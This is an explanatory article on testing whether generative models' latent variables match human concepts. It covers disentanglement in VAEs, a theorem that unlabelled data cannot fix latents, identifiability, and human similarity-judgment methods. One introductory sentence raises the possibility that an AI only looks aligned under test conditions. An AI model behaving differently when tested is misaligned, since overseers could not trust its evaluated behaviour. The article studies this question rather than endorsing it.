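# Testing whether the latent representations of generative models match human concepts

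## Latents, human concepts and what it means for them to match

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples, such as photographs or sentences, and then produces new data resembling them. It uses internal variables, called latents, that do not appear in the data and that nobody supplied as labels. Some latents behave like familiar concepts. For example, increasing one can make a drawn object larger, and increasing another can move it to the left. Researchers in machine learning and cognitive science have developed a range of tests for whether such latents correspond to the concepts people use.

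People have different reasons for wanting to know whether latents match human concepts. Scientists with large unlabelled data sets hope that a generative model will reduce the data to a few meaningful axes of variation. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* that such axes are most useful when researchers can understand them. People who produce images want to control the output, and *Controlling generative models with continuous factors of variations* (2020) reports finer control over an object's position in models whose latents keep separate properties apart. The question also matters for safety, because if an AI system has a goal that concerns honesty or people's welfare, what that goal refers to depends on what the system's internal variables pick out. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023)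 note in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* that watching outputs cannot settle whether a system will stay aligned with human values or only looks aligned under test conditions. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different learners settle on the same concepts, would reduce this worry if it were true.

### A model that draws shapes

We will use one small example throughout. In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) had a program draw a heart, an oval and a square at 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 rotations. Each combination gives one picture of 64 by 64 pixels, for a total of 737,280. A closely related public data set is called dSprites. Because a program drew the pictures, the experimenters know exactly which properties varied. These known properties are called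 ground-truth factors, and they are rarely available for natural photographs.

The model consists of two neural networks. An encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, ten in this case, and a decoder draws a picture from them. The ten numbers are the latents, and their values for a given picture are that picture's representation. Training adjusts both networks so that the redrawn picture resembles the original. Since the encoder has only ten numbers to describe 4,096 pixels, it has to find a compact description. Training uses no labels for size.

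After training, one latent tracked horizontal position, another vertical position and another size. Two more tracked rotation, and the remaining five carried almost no information. Higgins and colleagues saw this using latent traversals, in which they held nine latents fixed, varied the tenth and looked at what the decoder drew. Such a representation is disentangled, which *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) defines as having single latents that respond to changes in single factors and are relatively unaffected by changes in the others. In an entangled representation, the factors are mixed across latents, so changing one latent might move, shrink and rotate the shape at once.

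The two rotation latents seem to hold the cosine and sine of the angle, which is a sensible way to encode a quantity that returns to its starting value after a full turn. Most people, though, would probably count tilt as one property. The latents also repeat whenever the shape looks the same again, which happens after a quarter turn for a square and a half turn for an oval. So even in this toy case, the factor in the drawing program, the code in the model and the property a viewer sees differ slightly. Higgins and colleagues found that agreement with human intuition was very common but "not guaranteed", and a later theorem shows that no amount of unlabelled data could guarantee it without further assumptions.

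### What counts as a latent

The shapes model is a variational autoencoder, or VAE, a design that Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. They assume that each data point $x$ arises in two steps: nature draws hidden values $z$ from a simple distribution $p(z)$, the prior, and then draws $x$ from a distribution $p(x|z)$ that depends on them. The decoder approximates the second step. The encoder runs the other way and gives, for each picture, a distribution $q(z|x)$ over the values that could have produced it. Training maximises

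$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate redrawing. The second penalizes information, measured by how far the encoder's distribution departs from the prior. The original VAE has $\beta = 1$, and Higgins and colleagues used $\beta = 4$ for the model described above. A latent whose distribution equals the prior for every picture adds no penalty and carries no information about the picture, which is roughly the state of the five idle latents. It is fairly clear what to examine in a VAE, because the latents are the coordinates of $z$. VAEs remain relevant partly because, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes, autoencoders are now often components of larger systems.

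A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has no encoder in its basic form. A generator turns a vector of random numbers, the latents, into an image, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones. Changing the latents changes the image, but it is hard to find the latents that correspond to a given photograph. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) lists a network for this purpose among possible extensions, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) still describes the difficulty as an obstacle to using the latents. Ordinary GAN training also doesn't restrict how the generator uses its input. *InfoGAN* (2016) warns that single dimensions may therefore fail to match any meaningful feature, and adds a training term that ties a designated part of the input to the image. Later designs add other candidates for the latents. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture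 for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduces StyleGAN, which has a learned intermediate space between the random input and the image, and predicts that this space will be less entangled than the input.

In diffusion models, it is hard to say where the latents are. These models start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps until an image remains. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, considers four candidates: the starting noise, the encoded text prompt, the compressed image that some systems decode at the end, and the activations inside the denoising network, which differ at every step. She finds that none of them determines the image alone. A popular choice is "h-space", the activations at the narrowest layer of the denoising network across all steps. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable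 Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, swapped these activations between two generated faces while keeping the noise fixed. High-level content such as gender was swapped while the background stayed the same, so h-space holds much of what people would describe in the picture, but not everything in it. Newer diffusion models built on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, need a different choice, and *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) argues for the self-attention layers in the middle and deeper parts of the network.

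A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its designers usually don't designate any layer as the latent one. Each layer holds a long vector of activations, and a latent is a direction or feature in that vector that researchers identify afterwards. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives one method for doing this. It assumes that hidden variables such as topic, sentiment and tense determine how text is produced, and it tries to separate a model's activations, by a linear transformation, into one quantity for each variable. "Latent" now refers to a variable in the process that supposedly produced the data, rather than one inside the model. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same assumption for images, with colour, shape, size and location as examples. The assumption is useful for deriving results,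 but it places human concepts in the data by definition, and whether they are there is part of what a test should determine. It is safer to use "latent" only for variables inside the model.

### What counts as a human concept

In these tests, a human concept is a distinction that people use to sort, name, compare and predict things. With the concept "small", for example, people can pick the small shapes out of a pile, call them small, judge two of them to be alike, and expect a small shape to fit where a large one would not. Nobody can observe a concept directly. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, cognitive scientists usually treat people as black boxes and infer their representations from patterns of behaviour.

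In a sorting study, people divide pictures of shapes into groups, and the groups show which differences they attend to. In a naming study, they describe the pictures, and the experimenter looks at which pictures share a word. People can also judge similarity, either by rating it or by picking the odd one out of three items. Someone who sees a small heart, a small square and a large square, and picks the large square as the odd one out, has given size more weight than shape. Multidimensional scaling, a statistical method, can turn many such choices into a map on which similar items lie close together. In a generalisation study, the experimenter gives a made-up name to a few pictures and asks which others it applies to. If the examples are all small but otherwise varied, and people extend the name to other small shapes, they are using size to decide.

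People do not all have the same concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,010 meanings across 41 languages, in which number and kinship terms aligned well but words for natural kinds and common actions aligned much less. A study therefore often measures the concepts of a particular population. A ground-truth factor also need not be a human concept. The drawing program distinguishes 32 horizontal positions, whereas a person might think of position as left, middle or right, or as nearness to a corner. A model could therefore recover the program's factor perfectly and still divide the picture differently from the people who view it.

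### The analogy between minds and models, and its limit

Much of this also applies to models, because we can judge both minds and models by how they use a distinction. For example, *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) compares people's ratings of how natural an image looks with generative models' prediction errors on the same image. In the Thatcher effect, distorted facial features look grotesque in an upright face but much less so in an inverted one. The models' errors showed the same pattern, rising far more for distortions in upright faces. This comparison tests models much as a psychologist tests people, and it involves no latents.

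However, two systems can agree in every output while their representations differ, so behaviour alone cannot show that their representations match. Muttenthaler and colleagues illustrate this with quicksort and bubblesort, sorting algorithms that return the same ordered list by quite different steps. Disagreement in outputs is more informative, because it means that the systems differ in their representations, in how they get from representation to output, or in both.

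With people, the inference mostly has to stop there, since brain recordings give only a partial and indirect view. But an experimenter with access to a model can record every activation, set a latent to any value and run the decoder again to see what changes. This is a large advantage, although the experimenter still has to decide which activations to examine and what would count as their meaning.

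### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that the shapes model "has learned the concept of size" could mean at least four things, and different evidence bears on each.

A match could mean that the representation contains information about size. The usual test is a probe, a small predictor trained to read the size of the shape from the ten latents. A probe's success establishes little, because the raw pixels also contain the size, and any representation from which a decoder can redraw the picture accurately must contain it in some form.

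A stronger reading is that one latent carries size and little else. Traversals and scores against labelled factors test this. Burgess and colleagues showed that a model can encode a concept without meeting this standard. They trained two VAEs on pictures of a blurry spot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary one, with $\beta = 1$, spread the two coordinates over four latents, and at some points a tiny step in a latent made the spot jump or produced two spots. The other, with $\beta = 150$, used one latent for each coordinate and moved the spot smoothly.

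The announcement could also mean that the model and a person arrange pictures alike, placing the same ones near to and far from one another. To test this, researchers compare the model's distances between pictures with people's similarity judgments. This comparison can't show whether a single latent carries size, because a rotation of the latent space can mix all ten latents together without changing any distance. If $Q$ is the rotation, then $\|Qz - Qz'\| = \|z - z'\|$ for the latent vectors $z$ and $z'$ of any two pictures. Nor does a latent that carries only size guarantee a matching arrangement. It might put the two smallest sizes far apart and crowd the other four together, where people see six fairly even steps. Arrangement can also vary between kinds of model. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) reports a study by Schaerf, Alfarano and Postma in which similarities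 between colours in StyleGAN's latent space mirrored human perception, while those in the latent spaces of diffusion models did not.

In the strictest sense, a latent matches a concept if the model uses the latent as a person uses the concept. A probe cannot show this, since it may predict size from a latent that the decoder ignores. The relevant tests are interventions, in which the experimenter changes the latent and observes the output, and trials on new cases. Raising the size latent should enlarge a heart in the corner as well as a square in the centre, without changing position or tilt. Haas and colleagues ran a test of this kind on faces. They took the difference in h-space between a smiling and a non-smiling person, added it to the activations for a new face, and obtained a smile. That direction affects the generated image, but people also use the concept of a smile to recognise forced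 smiles and guess at moods.

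## Why a good fit to the data does not show a match

Generative models are trained to produce data like their examples, but doing this well doesn't remove the need to compare their latents with human concepts. Even if a model can redraw the pictures of shapes almost perfectly from a few independent latents, those latents don't have to be size, position and the other properties that vary. Many models with different latents generate exactly the same pictures, and no number of pictures is enough to determine which of these models training has found.

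### Mixing size and position

Suppose the shapes model has only two latents. The size of the shape depends on $z_1$ and its horizontal position on $z_2$, and both are independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new latents:

$$w_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both $w_1$ and $w_2$ are normal with mean 0 and variance $(1+1)/2 = 1$. Their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So $(w_1, w_2)$ has the same distribution as $(z_1, z_2)$. Geometrically, we have turned the plane of latents by 45 degrees and flipped it. The standard normal density doesn't change, because it depends only on the distance from the origin, and $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$.

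If $D(z_1, z_2)$ is the picture that the original decoder draws, let the new decoder undo the mixing before it draws:

$$D'(w_1, w_2) = D\!\left(\frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{2}},\; \frac{w_1 - w_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Every picture appears with the same probability as before, so the two models fit any data set equally well. But raising $w_1$ by 1 raises both $z_1$ and $z_2$ by about 0.71, which makes the shape grow and move to the right. Raising $w_2$ makes it grow and move to the left. Enlarging the shape without moving it requires raising $w_1$ and $w_2$ by the same amount. A linear probe could still read size from the sum of the two, but neither latent represents size on its own. Rotations by other angles also preserve the fit, so infinitely many models fit the data equally well.

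### The theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the problem arises for any set of two or more independent continuous latents, whether or not they are normal. Let $z$ have $d > 1$ components and density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$, from the range of $z$ onto itself, such that

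$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u, \qquad P(f(z) \le u) = P(z \le u) \ \text{ for all } u.$$

The condition on the derivatives means that a change in any old latent changes every new one, so the two sets are completely entangled. The equality of probabilities means that the old and new latents have the same distribution. As in the example, a decoder that first applies the inverse of $f$ produces the same data from the mixed latents. If a method that uses only the pictures finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to $z$, that representation is entangled with respect to $f(z)$. The pictures contain no evidence that $z$ produced them rather than $f(z)$.

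Simple rotation won't do for most distributions. If size and position were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the possible pairs would fill a square, and turning the square by 45 degrees would push its corners outside the allowed range. Locatello and colleagues take a detour through the normal distribution. They replace each latent by its percentile, using a function $g$, and convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal variable, using a function $h$. They then multiply by an orthogonal matrix $A$ (one that preserves distances) with no zero entries, and reverse the conversions:

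$$f = g^{-1} \circ h^{-1} \circ A \circ h \circ g.$$

Because $g$ and $h$ act on each latent separately, only $A$ mixes them. Suitable matrices are easy to find, such as those of the form $A = I - 2vv^{\top}$, where $v$ is a unit vector whose entries are neither zero nor $\sqrt{1/2}$.

The proof requires a density, so it does not cover factors with a few separate values, such as shape (heart, oval or square). It also requires independent latents, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without that condition. More importantly, the theorem limits what the data can establish but does not determine which model training will produce. A training method may favour one of the equivalent models, which researchers call an inductive bias. VAEs have such a bias because their encoders usually describe the uncertainty about each latent separately. If a picture shows position more precisely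 than size, the uncertainties about $w_1$ and $w_2$ are correlated, which such an encoder cannot express. The VAE objective therefore gives the unmixed model a better value than the mixed one. This helps explain how the shapes model could separate size from position without labels, but the preference comes from an encoder design chosen for convenience and is unrelated to how people see shapes.

### How reliable the preferences are

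Locatello and colleagues also tested whether such preferences reliably lead to disentangled latents. They used six methods, all VAEs with an added or strengthened penalty meant to separate the latents. They trained each method at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds on seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models. A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. The data sets were dSprites, three variants with colour, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream*, and three sets of pictures of three-dimensional objects. All models had ten latents and the same network architecture. The researchers used six published scores to measure how well the latents matched the ground-truth factors.

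The seed and the penalty strength mattered more than the method. On average, method accounted for 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together accounted for 59%, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the rest to the seed. In many cases, a run with a poor setting beat one with a good setting because it had a luckier seed. No method consistently outperformed the others, though the researchers fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, and a particular method might have done better with different ones.

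Training 50 models and keeping the best would largely solve this problem, but recognising the best one seems to require labels. Locatello and colleagues found no clear relation between the disentanglement scores and measures that need no labels, including the reconstruction error and the full VAE objective. They also tried choosing settings on one labelled data set and using them on another. The chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when the data set and score stayed the same, but in only 59.3% when the data set changed and 54.9% when both changed. Chance would give about 50%. Someone with unlabelled photographs therefore can't assume that a method that worked on dSprites will work on them, or tell from the fit whether it has.

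The scores did not always agree. Five of the six were correlated, strongly on dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions but only mildly on the other data sets. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models, eight data sets and seven scores. They traced the disagreements partly to different definitions of disentanglement and partly to how the scores estimate the relationship between factors and latents.

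Most of these methods penalise dependence between the latents. The penalties mostly act on values sampled from the encoder's distribution for a picture, but researchers usually analyse the mean of that distribution. As the penalty grew stronger in experiments, the sampled latents generally became less dependent on one another, while the means generally became more dependent. The theorem already shows that independence is not enough to single out size and position, and in these models the means often weren't independent either.

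All of this evidence comes from VAEs trained on fairly simple pictures, and Locatello and colleagues describe the data sets as toy-like. It does not show how often large image or language models recover the factors in their data. But there is little reason to expect checking for a match to be easier in those models, since their training data rarely come with known factors.

### What can make latents identifiable

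Latents are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them, except for harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. The theorem shows that independence alone cannot make latents identifiable, so something else has to rule out the mixed versions. Locatello and colleagues suggest using data ordered in time, pictures grouped by a shared property, and learners that can act on what they observe. Researchers have also used labels and restrictions on the decoder. The two-latent example shows why each of these can help.

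Suppose size varies more among pictures labelled A, with a variance of 4, while position still has a variance of 1. Within group A, the mixed latents $w_1$ and $w_2$ have a covariance of $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$ and a correlation of 0.6. If we assume the true latents are independent within every group, this correlation rules out the mixed pair. The label only has to mark a group in which the factors are distributed differently. It need not mention size, so it is often called an auxiliary variable.

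Time can help in the same way. In a film of the shapes, size might change slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive frames, and position faster, with a correlation of 0.5. Then $w_1$ in one frame has a correlation of $(0.9-0.5)/2 = 0.2$ with $w_2$ in the frame before, whereas $z_1$ is independent of $z_2$ in the frame before. If size and position changed at the same rate, this correlation would be zero and the film would not help rule out this particular mixture.

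With an intervention, a learner sees a picture before and after something enlarges the shape without changing anything else. One latent changes in the original model, while both change in the mixed model. This is direct evidence against the mixed model, provided the learner knows that only one property changed.

The remaining option is to restrict how latents can produce data. In linear independent component analysis, a classical method for recovering signals from their mixtures, each observation is a weighted sum of independent latents. These latents are identifiable if they are not normally distributed. Normal latents fail for the reason in the example. For images, a weighted sum is usually far too simple. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) lists other restrictions, for example that the contributions of separate concepts add up, or that objects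 never overlap, so that each pixel depends on only one of them. It also mentions results that identify the space of concepts up to a linear transformation. Such a result would not solve our problem, because the step from $z$ to $w$ is itself linear.

Zheng and colleagues try to avoid such restrictions. They assume that an unknown smooth, invertible function produces each picture from hidden variables, and that each picture comes with class labels, such as "shark" or "turtle". Some variables, such as lighting, do not depend on the class. Those that do are independent of one another once the class is known. An unknown table of zeros and ones records which variables each class involves. Sharks might involve "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles "ocean" and "shell".

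Their first theorem compares two classes at a time. Whatever is unique to sharks can be separated from everything that turtles involve, and vice versa. "Predator" and "sleek body" may still be mixed, since this comparison cannot distinguish them. To recover every class-dependent variable separately, Zheng and colleagues need an assumption called structural diversity. For each variable, there must be a group of classes in which exactly one class involves it and the other classes together involve all the other class-dependent variables. This result does not require the $2n+1$ classes that an older strategy needs for $n$ such variables. The guarantee also assumes that the fitted model matches the data distribution of every class exactly, as it could with unlimited data, that the data are varied enough to reveal the table, and that the estimation favours tables with few connections.

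These assumptions can fail in ordinary cases. Zheng and colleagues give the example of dog breeds that all share features such as barking and fur, with no feature that sets any breed apart. The recovered variables correlated better with the true ones in synthetic data that met their conditions than in synthetic data that did not. Five sets of real images had no true values to compare with, so they varied each recovered latent and looked at the result. They named the effects "sleeve length", "torso length" and "shoulder width" for pullovers, and "monochrome" for a panda. The names are plausible, but they are the researchers' interpretation of a few selected latents. Some latents for faces remained entangled.

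### Factors of the data and concepts of people

Even a perfect identifiability result would only show that a model recovers the variables that produced the data. These need not be human concepts, although Zheng and colleagues call them concepts. For example, when a car approaches a fixed camera above a straight road, its image grows and moves down the frame. One variable, the distance to the camera, accounts for both changes, so a model with a single latent for distance has correctly identified what varies in these pictures. People can still distinguish the image's size from its vertical position, and would notice at once if a car grew without moving down.

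The supposedly harmless changes can also cause a mismatch with human concepts. In Zheng and colleagues' result, each recovered latent equals a true variable after some unknown invertible transformation. This transformation can stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another, so a size latent could be correct under the theorem even if it spaced sizes quite differently from the way people do.

Labels are a separate problem because they put human distinctions into the data. If people sorted the pictures into sharks and turtles, the latents that a model recovers are familiar partly because of that sorting. This may be exactly what an engineer wants, but it weakens the inference that the model found human concepts on its own. A different set of classes could have led the model to different latents.

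### One picture, two kinds of internal organisation

The same argument applies inside any network, not only to the latents that feed a decoder. *Learning the identity* (2026) notes that if an early part $g_1$ of a network passes its result to a later part $g_2$, one can insert any invertible change $h$ after $g_1$ and undo it at the start of $g_2$ without changing the outputs. In the simple networks examined there, which learned only to return their input, the randomness of training favoured characteristic solutions whose individual layers were often far from simply copying. A network can therefore end up with a particular internal arrangement because of the training algorithm.

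Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) go further in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They suspect that networks trained in the usual way, by many small corrections towards a fixed objective, tend to end up with a "fractured entangled representation". A concept is fractured if the network handles it with several unconnected mechanisms when one would be enough. It is entangled, in their sense, if changing it also changes things that should be independent of it, as when changing the hair colour in an image also alters the foliage in the background. They call the opposite a "unified factored representation".

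Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture, and recording one neuron's output at every pixel produces an image of what that neuron contributes. One of these networks draws a skull and comes from Picbreeder, a former website where users bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel, and its picture looks the same as the original.

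The two networks look very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has irregular internal patterns that become symmetric only at the output. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, some weights opened the mouth or made one eye wink while the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight mostly distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. They chose the examples they show to present both networks at their best, and published all the others. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as two representations that are equivalent on the observed data but behave differently under intervention.

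Kumar and colleagues think the patchwork is unlikely to be a rotated version of something orderly, like $w_1$ and $w_2$ above, because the patterns contain so much fine detail that looks nothing like a skull. They also looked at the activations along different axes and changed the weights in random directions, which does not depend on how one lists the neurons. The evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways, while the trained one did not. A simple rotation is therefore a poor explanation, although these tests can't rule out every more complicated change of coordinates.

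Kumar and colleagues analyse only three pictures, a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and present the work as a position paper. Each network produces a single picture, whereas a generative model usually has to produce many. The two methods of producing the skull also differ in several ways at once, since the evolved networks started simple, had no fixed target and were shaped by people's choices at every step. Those choices matter here because users probably favoured pictures whose variations made sense to them, which may explain why the weights of the surviving networks control things people have words for.

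Kumar and colleagues give examples of inconsistent behaviour in large models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three of three trials, but got the total wrong in three of three when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. GPT-4o's image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. These examples are suggestive at best, because a model could have a single mechanism for adding and still fail by misreading one of the questions. Correct answers from a later model would not show that its representation was no longer fractured, since the network trained to draw the skull also produces the correct output everywhere.

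Several follow-up papers test whether ordinary training has to end this way. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) uses the same Picbreeder pictures and reports that trained networks do develop organised internal representations, but only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) keep the usual training but add a second network that learns to compress the first one's activations, so the first must draw a butterfly while keeping its activations easy to compress. Its butterfly is nearly identical to a normally trained network's, but its internal patterns follow the butterfly's symmetry better. On a small arithmetic task, division modulo 97, a network with this addition learned to solve unseen problems in about a twelfth as many training steps as one without it. So the fractured skull seems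 to come from particular training choices rather than from gradient-based learning itself. Two of the second paper's four authors also worked on the original paper, and independent tests on large generative models would carry more weight.

A well-organised representation may still differ from the one people have. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, report that organised networks lose less of what they know when further training covers only part of a picture, so the organisation has practical effects. They also point out that the same data nearly always allow several good organisations. For example, between $-1$ and $1$, the function $y = |x|$ is a V, but it is also one stretch of a repeating triangle wave. A network could represent either in an organised way. A small change to a weight might make the V steeper in the first representation,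 or make the wave repeat more often in the second. Someone who has seen only that stretch of the curve may have either continuation in mind, and we can find out which by asking them to draw the rest.

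## Measuring the human concepts first

A person can complete a curve in a few seconds but can't draw everything they understand by "tool" or "valuable". A tester has to infer such concepts from simpler answers, and different kinds of questions reveal different aspects of a concept. It helps to collect the answers before looking at the model's latents, because someone who looks at a traversal first will usually think of a word that fits it, and may then treat that word as a concept people already had.

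### What to ask people

The most direct method is to ask people about a chosen attribute, for example by having them label each shape as small or large, or rate its size from 1 to 7. The answers are easy to compare with a latent, and people tend to agree on them. *Human shape perception spontaneously discovers the biological origin* reports ratings of unfamiliar shapes on eight chosen attributes, including size and spikiness. On seven of the eight, people agreed at least as well as when they arranged the shapes freely by similarity. But ratings can't show whether anyone would have thought of spikiness without being asked. The question may also influence later answers, so participants in *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* arranged pictures by similarity before rating how animate the objects were.

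In free naming and listing, participants choose which attributes to mention. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, describe a collection of 5,929 properties that people listed for 638 objects. Such lists contain entries like "is a tool" and "heavy" for "hammer". They show what people find worth mentioning, but they rarely record how strongly a property applies and often omit properties that most objects share. They also depend on the situation people have in mind. For example, few people asked about tomatoes will mention that one can throw them. Distinctions that lack a convenient word are hard to find this way.

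A category hierarchy puts robins under birds and birds under animals. A tester can use it to check whether a model separates animals from tools before it separates robins from chickens. But a hierarchy treats all members of a category alike, whereas people consider a robin a more typical bird than a chicken. It also misses properties shared by things in different branches, such as being red.

Similarity ratings measure how alike two objects are, with no attribute specified. Large sets require many ratings, since 1,854 objects form 1,717,731 pairs. Participants also have to decide for themselves what kind of similarity to rate, and their choice affects the results. *Assessing psychological, neural and AI-based representational geometries across multiple similarity properties* reports ratings of 280 objects on eight properties, including colour, shape and scariness, which produced three different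 mental spaces.

In an odd-one-out task, the third item provides a context for comparing the other two. Zheng, Baker and colleagues suggest that people might pair a tomato with milk, since both are food, if the third object is a table, but might pair the milk with wine if the third object is wine. People don't have to put anything into words or use a rating scale. But each answer is only a choice among three options, so the method needs a great many answers.

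### From choices to dimensions

The largest collection of such answers uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 objects that have names in American English. *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) derived 49 dimensions from 1.46 million choices. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) extended this to 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people and obtained 66 dimensions. Participants picked the odd one out of three photographs without captions or instructions on how to choose, typically in under three seconds. The objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so even the larger collection covers less than half a per cent of them.

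Zheng, Baker and colleagues introduced the method that turns these choices into dimensions, sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE). It gives each object $i$ a list $x_i$ of numbers, none of them negative, that say how strongly the object has each property. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, which is large when both score highly on the same dimensions. The predicted probability that people pair $i$ with $j$, and so choose $k$ as the odd one out, is

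$$P(\text{pair } i,j) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}.$$

Suppose there are only two dimensions, "red" and "throwable". A tomato has the values (1.18, 0.71), a lipstick (1.18, 0) and a rock (0, 0.71). The similarities are about 1.39 for tomato and lipstick, 0.50 for tomato and rock, and 0 for lipstick and rock. Raising $e$ to these powers gives 4.02, 1.66 and 1, so the formula predicts that 60 per cent of people will choose the rock as the odd one out, 25 per cent the lipstick and 15 per cent the tomato.

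In practice, nobody supplies the values or the names of the dimensions. The program starts with 90 random numbers for each object and adjusts them to minimise

$$-\sum_{\text{choices}} \log P(\text{observed pair}) + \lambda \sum_i \|x_i\|_1.$$

The first term rewards accurate prediction. The second penalises the sum of all the values, which pushes most of them towards zero. Hebart and colleagues used validation data to choose $\lambda$, then discarded every dimension on which no object reached 0.1. Because the result depends on the random start, they ran the procedure 72 times and kept the run whose dimensions reappeared most reliably in the other runs.

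Without the restrictions on the values, the human dimensions would have the same problem as the mixed latents $w_1$ and $w_2$. Rotating all the lists together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. But rotating the lipstick's values by 45 degrees turns (1.18, 0) into (0.83, 0.83), which raises their sum from 1.18 to about 1.67. The penalty thus favours axes on which most objects score zero. This is a reasonable assumption about concepts, since most objects are neither red nor edible, but the choices alone don't establish it. The penalty also leaves some ambiguity. When Zheng, Baker and colleagues repeated their fit with different random starts, they got between 47 and 50 dimensions, of which only about 39 on average matched closely between two runs.

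The number of dimensions also depends on the method. If two dimensions have the same value $a$ for every object, a single dimension with the value $\sqrt{2}\,a$ predicts the same choices at a lower penalty, so the fit tends to merge properties that usually occur together. More data can separate them again. Some of the 66 dimensions come from splitting earlier ones, such as one that had combined "green" with "plant-related". Hebart and colleagues estimate that the number would level off at about 67.5 with unlimited data. Gauthaman (2025) analysed the same judgments differently and found a power-law spectrum, in which each further dimension matters a little less and there is no natural cutoff. Neither analysis shows that the mind contains exactly 66 object concepts.

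People named the dimensions afterwards. Participants chose labels such as "food-related" and "red" for the original 49, and Riesenhuber (2020) notes in *How the mind sees the world* that most dimensions received highly consistent labels. One of the researchers labelled the 66 later dimensions alone, so those names have less support, although his labels for the original 49 had mostly agreed with the participants'.

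There are better ways to check the dimensions than asking whether their names sound plausible. Zheng, Baker and colleagues collected 43,200 choices covering every possible triplet of 48 objects, then refitted the model without any triplet containing two or more of those objects. The predicted similarities correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones. Predictions of how typical an object is of its category were less accurate, with a median correlation of 0.55 across nine categories and $-0.14$ for animals. Another check is to show people example pictures from the two ends of a dimension, without naming it, and ask them to place new objects along it. Riesenhuber reports that such ratings could predict people's similarity judgments. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* applied the same method to videos and found 28 dimensions. Similarities computed from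 21 new participants' ratings on these dimensions correlated at 0.78 with the model's. So people can use the dimensions, although this doesn't prove that they used them when making the original choices.

### The noise ceiling

Suppose 60 per cent of people really do choose the rock, and the rest split 25 to 15 between the other two items, the tomato and the lipstick, in one order or the other. A model that chooses the rock matches 60 per cent of people, and any other choice would match fewer. Sixty per cent is therefore the noise ceiling for this triplet, the best score any model can expect. Random guessing would score 33.3 per cent.

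Now consider many triplets with the same split. A model gives the most common answer on five out of every seven and the second most common on the other two, so it agrees with $(5 \times 60 + 2 \times 25)/7 = 50$ per cent of choices. Its share of the distance from chance to the ceiling is

$$\frac{50 - 33.3}{60 - 33.3} \approx 0.63.$$

The raw score suggests that the model is wrong half the time, but much of the shortfall comes from disagreement among people.

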